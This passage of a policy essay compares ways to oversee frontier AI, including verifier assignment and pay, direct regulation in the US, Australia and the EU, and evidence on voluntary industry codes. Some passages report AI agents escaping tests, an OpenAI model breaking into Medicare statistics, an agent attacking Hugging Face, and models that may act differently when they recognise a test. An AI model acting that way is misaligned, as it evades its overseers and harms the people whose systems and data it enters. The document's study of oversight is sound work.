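The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so for a few years issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other to grade the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Standard & Poor's gave lower grades than Moody's during those years. The difference disappeared once issuers paid both agencies. Standard & Poor's raised its grades mainly for bonds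 that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where the incentive to give higher grades was strongest.

The SEC began officially recognizing rating agencies in 1975, when it let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good grades from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". Other regulators adopted the term. A good rating now had legal value to banks, insurers and funds, even if they didn't trust it. The SEC granted the designation through staff letters, without clear published criteria, until Congress created a formal registration system in 2006.

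By then banks were bundling home loans into complicated securities. A bank could show a draft to several rating agencies and hire the ones that offered the best ratings. In 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and 83% of them were later downgraded, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that investigated the crash for the government. Conflicts of interest were only part of the reason. The agencies also badly misjudged house prices, as did many investors risking their own money.

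More competition among rating agencies didn't solve the problem. Becker and Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher grades, and their grades became worse at predicting default. Hadfield and Clark's case for competition assumes that verifiers will compete to achieve the government's outcome better or more cheaply. When clients choose their verifier and the outcome is hard to see, verifiers may compete by being lenient instead.

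The crisis also casts doubt on Ball's collective punishment. The SEC never withdrew its recognition from any of the three largest agencies, and doing so would have disrupted the many investors who relied on their ratings. In 2015, the SEC barred Standard & Poor's from rating one type of commercial mortgage security for a year. An AI commission would probably find a limited suspension like this easier to use, such as barring a verifier from taking new clients or from assessing biological risks.

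In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to new structured securities, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The final law ordered a study instead, and the SEC did not adopt the idea.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Economists tested a similar idea on polluting factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to commission a yearly audit and send it to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the usual system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one with four changes:

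- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other technicians returned unannounced to some factories and repeated the measurements, which the study calls back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with the back-checks earned more.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in chimney smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone can't explain the improvement.

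The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The dirtiest ones made the largest cuts, probably because they faced the heaviest penalties once the regulator knew how much they really polluted.

This trial was randomised, so it is better evidence about auditors' incentives than the history of credit ratings. But the four changes were made together, so we can't tell how much any one of them would achieve alone. Assigning auditors at random without back-checking their work, for example, might have produced auditors who were independent but lazy.

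### Who should choose and pay the verifiers of AI

These results suggest that developers should not choose their own verifiers or pay them directly. The Accord's signatories choose their own verifiers, as does anyone who hires a verifier under California's laws. The bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives also lets developers choose, although its fresh assessments resemble Gujarat's back-checks.

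Congress could change this without giving up competition. Suppose it licensed four verifiers and collected a fee from each very large developer. The under secretary would assign one verifier to Marlow by lot for two years and pay it from the pooled fees. A second verifier would repeat a random tenth of the tests. Verifiers whose results held up would get more work, so the four would compete on accuracy.

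Marlow would lose some real advantages of choosing its own verifier. It could no longer leave a slow or incompetent one, and it would have to show its secrets to a firm it hadn't picked. It should be able to object to a verifier with a conflict of interest and to complain about a poor one. Random assignment is also harder to combine with Ball's voluntary scheme, because developers that disliked their assigned verifier could leave. The safe harbour would have to be valuable enough to keep them in.

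Back-checks will be harder to copy than central payment. A technician can measure the concentration of dust in a chimney with a standard instrument and compare it with a legal limit. If an auditor's readings are far below the back-checks at many factories, the auditor is probably dishonest. An AI model's score, however, depends on how testers phrase their questions, which tools they give the model and how many attempts they make. The model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want. Two honest verifiers could therefore get different results from Marlow's model, with one getting dangerous help in 1 of 20 attempts and the other in 4 of 20.

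A second verifier can recheck some findings, such as whether the lab tested for six weeks, whether an alarm stopped an agent within 60 seconds, or how many of a fixed set of 1,000 requests got past a filter. Back-checks could work well for these. They would do much less for the overall judgment that the FRONTIER Act calls for, because nobody can measure the true chance of a disaster. Verifiers could at least record each estimate and the reasons for it, so that another verifier could see where they disagreed.

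Honest audits also worked in Gujarat because the regulator could act on them. Under the FRONTIER Act's verifier provision, Marlow could face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to answer a report. The provision sets no fine for failing to fix a fault, though the under secretary's regulations could require repairs. The power to suspend a model applies only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Fathom wants Congress to let the government intervene earlier, once a verifier has found a gap in a lab's safeguards.

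## The case for direct regulation by government

Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier would do most of the checking. Supporters of direct regulation instead want a government agency that sets the requirements, inspects developers and can keep a dangerous model off the market. Their starting point is that most people affected by AI accidents don't belong to any industry body.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), also in The Straits Times, reported that the warning went to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. The breach did little damage.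 But if an industry body had written the rules for containing AI agents, OpenAI would have helped to choose the body's board, while Medicare would have had no say. Independent board members might have represented outsiders, but voters could not have removed them as they can remove a government.

Developers can also refuse to join a private body or resign from it, but they can't opt out of a statute. This argument is strong against SAFA and the Accord. It is weaker against Thomas's supervised SRO, because membership would be mandatory for every large developer, though Congress would still have to impose that requirement.

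The third argument is that a private body can delay legislation by seeming to fill the gap. The White House chose to wait for the labs to agree among themselves, and two months after the Accord there was still no federal statute. Trump opposed new rules anyway, so the Accord may have changed little. The conditions companies attach to accepting federal rules pose a clearer danger. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, June 2026) criticised OpenAI's proposed framework for specifying preemption, the overriding of state laws, far more fully than the methods for measuring risk. If Congress enacted the finished parts first, states would lose their laws before anyone had built the federal tests.

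### Amodei's agency

The most prominent proposal for direct regulation is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published in June 2026. He compared frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He had previously supported only transparency laws, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He changed his position after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a model could do to cybersecurity.

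Amodei now wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft designs. Outside specialists would have to test the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The testers could work for the agency or for private organisations it authorised, so his proposal is compatible with Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets.

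Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework alongside the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, a tenth of Thomas's threshold, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would write and follow its own safety framework, publish a risk report at least every six months, and give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models. The evaluator would publish its own view of the risks. To stop developers from looking for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

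Anthropic is less definite about blocking models and offers a range of options. The agency could act if a developer had not published its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. One option would require the agency to go to court for any of these measures. Another would bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

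Suppose Marlow's evaluator concludes that a new model is safe, but the agency's biologists think it could help someone make a weapon. Under the second safeguard, the agency could stop the model only by showing that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had seen too little. This protects Marlow from a hostile administration, but it leaves the most important judgment to a private evaluator.

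The framework is also weaker than aviation law, because a developer would not need a certificate before releasing a model. The developer would publish its test results at release, and the agency would look for violations. Even the Medicare breach might not have been reportable. Nobody was hurt, so it would probably have counted as a "critical safety incident" only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

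### Bills and laws in the United States

Two recent state laws, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to disclose how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, as California already did. Illinois also requires safety audits. Amodei wants government to be able to block models, but neither law gives the state that power. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

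US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. It would allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. In the earlier example, Marlow saved $50 million by skipping six weeks of tests. If that counted as a single continuing violation, it would take 200 days of maximum fines to cancel the gain, and Marlow might have replaced the model by then. Companies can therefore treat a government fine as a business expense as easily as a FINRA fine, but a power to stop sales would be harder to ignore.

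### Australia's plan

The Australian government responded to the Medicare breach with a plan for binding rules. On 10 November 2026 it announced six duties for frontier AI companies that operate in Australia, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
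- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. One recommendation was to consider changes to criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

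The government has yet to make most of the difficult decisions. It has not published a bill or a start date, and it has not defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a reportable incident. It also has not decided how large the penalties should be or whether directors could face them personally. "Rapidly" could mean very different things too. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and reported it at least ten days later, on 10 September. That would have missed New York's 72-hour limit, but it might have met the 15-day limit that Anthropic proposes.

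The government must also decide how it can use a company's report. If it can use every detail to prosecute the company, engineers will hesitate to investigate near misses or write about them candidly. But if the law protects companies too broadly from such use, a company could escape punishment by confessing. A parliamentary committee recommended expanding protections of this kind, and the review recommended exploring similar ones, but the announcement of the six duties did not mention any.

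### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act is already in force, but the EU relied on outsiders to work out what the law requires in practice. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also reduce "systemic" risks, which the Commission takes to include large cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act does not specify which tests a provider should run or how often, so it calls for a code of practice to supply those details.

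Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including the companies that make the models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was adequate. Companies could argue over the drafts, but they did not control the drafting committee or approve the final text.

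The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that for companies that sign, the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, for example by comparing their own measures with those in the code, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing therefore saves companies paperwork but doesn't give them immunity. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but the Act still binds them.

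The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists twenty-one companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was on the list. Meta refused to sign in 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta lost the easier way of proving compliance but still had the same legal duties. Under a purely voluntary scheme, refusing would have left it with no such duties.

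Harmonised standards may eventually replace much of the code. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a standard, and the organisation's committees, which often include company engineers, draft and agree the text. If the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it, companies that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume they meet the legal duties the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is close to deemed status and stronger than the benefit of signing the code. In *EU Publishes Final Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, William Fry expected the code to be the default route for some providers until such standards exist. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to have been adopted yet.

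### What the Commission has done with its powers

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, examine models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

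So far the European Commission has mostly asked questions. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

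On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

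The Commission may next formally investigate both companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, reported that it planned to open proceedings in December but might wait until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. As of 4 December, it does not appear to have fined any developer or restricted any model under these powers.

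A case could depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing unless the model escapes and affects the European market. If a court disagreed, the Commission would have little power over testing, when the most serious incidents of 2026 happened.

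### Objections and replies

Legislation is slow, as Amodei admits. The AI Act entered into force in 2024, but the Commission could not fine a model provider until two years later. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that the code of practice, due in May 2025, came out in July, three weeks before the duties began. The Accord's signatories, by contrast, gave themselves four months to produce minimum standards.

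Governments can respond by putting broad duties in the statute and details in documents that officials can revise. The AI Act set a general duty to reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice named loss of control as one of those risks before any agent had attacked Hugging Face. The Commission could therefore ask about the attack without waiting for a new law. A statute that listed particular tests would have become outdated much faster. But the Commission plans to review the code only "at least every two years", which would be far too slow if Hassabis is right that tests need revising every quarter.

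David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects that each model would also be delayed, waiting for approval while Chinese competitors face no such constraint. He called Amodei's proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for long queues, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Fortune counters that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Anthropic's framework doesn't require approval before release, so it would not create a queue. Sacks's objection is stronger against a true equivalent of aircraft certification. Chinese developers must also follow security rules, although those serve different purposes.

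Governments also struggle to match the salaries that labs pay. Before its enforcement powers began, the EU's AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The chief executive of Australia's computer society asked where the government's plan provided for people to do the testing. Forty staff would allow five for each of eight leading developers, which is enough to read reports and ask good questions but probably not to repeat many tests. The EU also has a panel of 60 independent scientists to supplement its staff, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Governments would still need some specialists to supervise an SRO, but fewer than for direct regulation.

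Regulators also depend on what companies know. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example by checking how much computing power a developer used. Legally requiring companies to answer questions is still better than asking them to, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, but neither helps much when the company doesn't know the answer.

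The most serious objection may be political. An agency strong enough to block a model could also punish a company that the president dislikes. Liccardo (2026) complained in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* that the Trump administration had proposed federal vetting of models and then quickly backtracked. To limit the political risk, Anthropic proposes requiring equal treatment of similar models and fast court review. Foreign regulators also face outside pressure. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a law other than the AI Act, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Even if the Commission has the legal power to ban an American model, it may decide not to use it.

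### The first pen and the last word

Direct regulation and a supervised industry body both need a statute that binds every large developer, and both draw on private expertise. They differ mainly in who drafts the detailed rules and who makes the final decision.

| | Who drafts the detail | Who approves it | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's supervised SRO | The industry body | The supervising agency | The supervising agency |
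| EU code of practice | Independent experts | The Commission and the AI Board | The Commission |
| Australia's plan | The government's Office of AI, with other agencies | The government and parliament | Undecided |
| Anthropic's framework | Each developer, for its own models | Nobody in advance; an agency checks for violations | An agency or a court |

Although only Anthropic's proposal borrows from the FAA, it gives companies more control over the first draft than Thomas's does. By contrast, the *Office of AI* in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet is responsible for designing the country's standards within government.

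The first draft of a rule matters because whoever wants to change it has to make the case. In the earlier dispute, Marlow's model had to pass further tests because it scored 58 on a biology test with a limit of 50. If the labs had drafted that rule, they might have proposed a limit of 60, which would have spared Marlow the further tests. The supervisor could have insisted on 50, but its few biologists would have had to explain why 60 was too high, and the board they had to convince would have been advised by the best-paid engineers in the industry. If officials had proposed 50 first, the labs would have had to show that 60 was safe.

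Thomas would give a government supervisor the final say, but he expects most disputes to end in a settlement between the lab and the SRO's examiners, so officials might never decide them. Under direct regulation, the examiners who negotiate the settlement would be officials. Supporters of an industry body value its distance from government because a president could order officials to be lenient with a favoured lab, but those who prefer direct regulation worry more about examiners whose budget and careers depend on the industry.

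## Do industry codes without penalties change what companies do?

Most AI safety promises, including the Accord, carry no penalty of their own. Companies might still keep them out of conviction, to protect their reputation or because the advice is useful. There are only a few years of evidence on whether AI companies do, and the companies themselves wrote much of it. The record is longer for the American chemical industry, which has had a voluntary code since the late 1980s. Federal law required both members and non-members to report their pollution, so researchers could compare the two groups.

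### Responsible Care

In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas and killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. Favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made every member adopt it.

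The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but didn't specify what results companies should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone by the time King and Lenox wrote.

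King and Lenox, two business-school researchers, used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of factory emissions, to study 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They also allowed for each plant's size and branch of industry. A paint factory that emitted 130 weighted pounds counted as dirty if paint factories of its size typically emitted 100, even if a fertiliser plant emitted 1,000.

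On this measure, dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme in 1990, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. In a second analysis, which compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test was weak because it relied on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The results give no sign that Responsible Care improved its members' performance, but they don't firmly establish that it did harm.

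The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully announce a large reduction and still lag behind its competitors. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and other outsiders may have turned their attention to companies that hadn't joined.

The association's spokesman, Terry Yosie, defended the programme in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He said a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and pointed out that the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg had formally recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives. That recognition came two years after King and Lenox had found no benefit for pollution, which suggests that official praise can depend more on a programme's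 prominence than on its results.

### Why a weak code attracts poor performers

Suppose a code calls for pollution controls that cost $10 million, which a clean company already has and a dirty one doesn't. Membership is worth $1 million to the clean company, which already has a fairly good reputation, and $6 million to the dirty one, which faces more lawsuits and campaigns. If the association checks its members, the dirty company stays out, because it would spend $10 million to gain $6 million. If nobody checks, it joins without installing the controls and still gains the $6 million, a problem economists call adverse selection.

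Joining can also change how companies behave. King and Lenox describe membership as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike, and as a kind of insurance, because a member that has an accident can say it was following accepted practice. Members then have less reason to spend money on prevention. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to free ride and let others protect the industry's reputation.

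Large companies, well-known companies and companies that made little besides chemicals were also more likely to join, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. The programme's members were dirtier than non-members from the start and remained so. King and Lenox found no wave of dirty companies joining after 1990, or of clean ones leaving.

Adverse selection makes the programme hard to judge. If the companies that join are those that struggle to cut pollution, members will look worse than non-members even if the code helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001.

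Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. For example, if local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join, and joining would make its Louisiana plant a member too. The New Jersey officials have no direct influence on pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from membership. This method, which economists call instrumental variables, assumes that Dow doesn't copy cleaner technology from one plant to the other. They also used other predictors of membership, such as whether a company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

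The researchers estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the gap equalled about four years of reductions. The exact size of the effect is doubtful, because *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft covering fewer plants, found no statistically significant average effect on pollution per employee. Neither version gives any evidence that the code reduced members' pollution.

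The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

The most likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, so good advice on preventing one is worth following even without the threat of penalties. Cutting emissions, by contrast, costs the company money and mostly benefits its neighbours. For the same reason, a code without penalties is much more likely to get Marlow, the imaginary AI lab, to share warnings than to delay a release.

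### Outside certification and a regulator in the background

The association later accepted that self-assessment wasn't enough. From 2005, every member had to hire an accredited auditor to examine its headquarters and a sample of its plants, and had to renew its certification every three years. Many proposals for AI include a similar requirement.

Third-party certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, comparing the change in members' emissions after certification with the change in non-members' emissions over the same years. It found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

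One reason may be that the auditors checked a company's management system. The certificate set no limit on emissions, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explained in a conference paper, so a company with a written plan, a responsible manager and a record of yearly reviews could pass while polluting as much as before. The Accord's audits may have the same problem, since each lab decides what its own controls should achieve.

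In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, by contrast, King counts impartial checking among the features of successful programmes, but together with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. The later studies are consistent with this view, because they suggest only that impartial checking achieves little by itself.

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions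 or had a poor compliance record.

Surveillance helped while threats did not, perhaps because regular inspections give a company a continuing reason to keep its word. A company that signs a promise to escape a particular penalty may do just enough to escape it. Companies that sign only under threat may also be the least willing to change, in which case the threat itself did no harm.

Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for those with clean records. Regulators reduced their scrutiny of self-policing facilities, which makes sense for a company with a good record but is risky for one that has broken the law before.

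These findings complicate the earlier calculation, in which the threat of a costly statute persuaded Marlow to follow a code. A government may achieve more by watching every lab closely than by pressing a reluctant one to sign a code. But the factories in these studies already had to obey the Clean Air Act, and inspectors could visit them. No federal inspector had a comparable role when American AI companies made their first joint safety promises in 2023.

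### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic test of those promises. Sixteen companies signed, fifteen in 2023 and Apple in 2024. Their eight commitments covered testing, information sharing, security, bug reporting, labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks and the use of AI for public benefit.

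Wang and colleagues used the wording of the commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. The researchers didn't count leaks or news reports.

Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. However, some of them did little model development of their own, so the promise hardly suited them.

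The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, each at least 60%. The Forum may have helped them, but its members are also among the largest developers and can afford to document their work. The selection problem here is the reverse of the one in the chemical studies, because the companies most able to score well joined the association.

Wang and colleagues had no comparable group of non-signatories and did not measure what the signatories were doing before they signed. A company that already ran a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders who find flaws) could earn a point without changing anything. The score measures how much of the promised behaviour companies documented, so it can't show how much of that behaviour the promise caused.

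It is unclear whether Google broke its promises by delaying disclosure of Gemini's break-ins of May 2026. The companies had promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, but had not set a deadline or promised to tell the public about every incident.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal, state what evidence would show that a company has met it, and apply only to companies for which they make sense. They also suggest that companies report publicly on their progress six months after signing, which the Accord does not require.

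### Seoul and the retreat from promises to stop

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 each promised to decide what level of severe risk was intolerable, publish a framework for staying below it, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published the framework they promised, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. This was the easier part of the promise, because a company can write a framework in a few months, whereas stopping work on a valuable model could cost it billions.

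The promise to stop has weakened since then. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company also introduced public roadmaps and risk reports, so outsiders may learn more about its plans despite the weaker pledge.

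A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful lab stops and the others continue, customers and researchers may move to less careful labs, and the world may be no safer. But competition is also the main reason a lab might release a model too early, so a promise that lapses when rivals are close behind will probably lapse when the public most needs it.

The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which made no exception for competition. Anthropic could reply that the commitment let each company set its own limits and revise them. No one has the authority to settle the question, because the signatories didn't create a body to interpret their promises or monitor compliance.

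Yet nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed training its latest model, so a company can evidently slow down without having promised to. The loss of the pledge matters mostly to outsiders, who could have asked Anthropic under the old policy to show why it was not pausing and now have to rely on its judgment.

### Two replies from supporters of voluntary codes

Supporters can fairly object that disclosure scores don't measure safety. A lab might guard its model weights well without saying how, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that security is a legitimate reason for not disclosing details. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish this information. The low score for security is therefore poor evidence that the models are easy to steal.

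The scores can also be too high, because a lab earns its point by describing a security programme, and the researchers couldn't go inside to check whether it worked. King and Lenox had an advantage because the law required factories to report physical emissions. But those reports still came from the companies, and King and Lenox warn that members might have looked dirtier simply because they reported more carefully.

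The second reply is that voluntary frameworks gave lawmakers something to build on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published theirs by May 2024, more than a year before the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53, a 2025 law requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The legislature noted in SB 53 that such frameworks were already an industry practice among major developers, but that not all of these developers reported consistently. This is good evidence that the voluntary frameworks shaped the law.

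The overlap is now large enough for one document to serve both purposes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model text for an imaginary developer and marks whether each clause comes from the European code, the Californian law or neither. It follows the structure of the labs' own frameworks, with tiers of risk and safeguards for each tier.

Laws and regulations also came to cover most of the activities in the chemical industry's original Responsible Care programme. The share rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite. Legislators may have borrowed from the programme or reached the same ideas independently. Either way, companies that had followed the programme were better prepared for the law.

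A law can require companies to follow their own voluntary frameworks without making those frameworks any stronger. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that promises six weeks of testing and stops after two may face a penalty, but it probably won't if it first reduces the promise to two weeks and explains why. The European code gives companies less freedom, because the Commission can judge whether their measures are adequate under the AI Act.

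### How much weight the evidence can bear

Codes without penalties seem most useful for spreading knowledge that companies already want, such as how to prevent an explosion or block a known attack on a model. The evidence gives little reason to expect a lab to keep a promise that requires a large sacrifice, especially if outsiders can't tell whether it did. Hiring an auditor is unlikely to change this unless the code specifies the result the lab must achieve.

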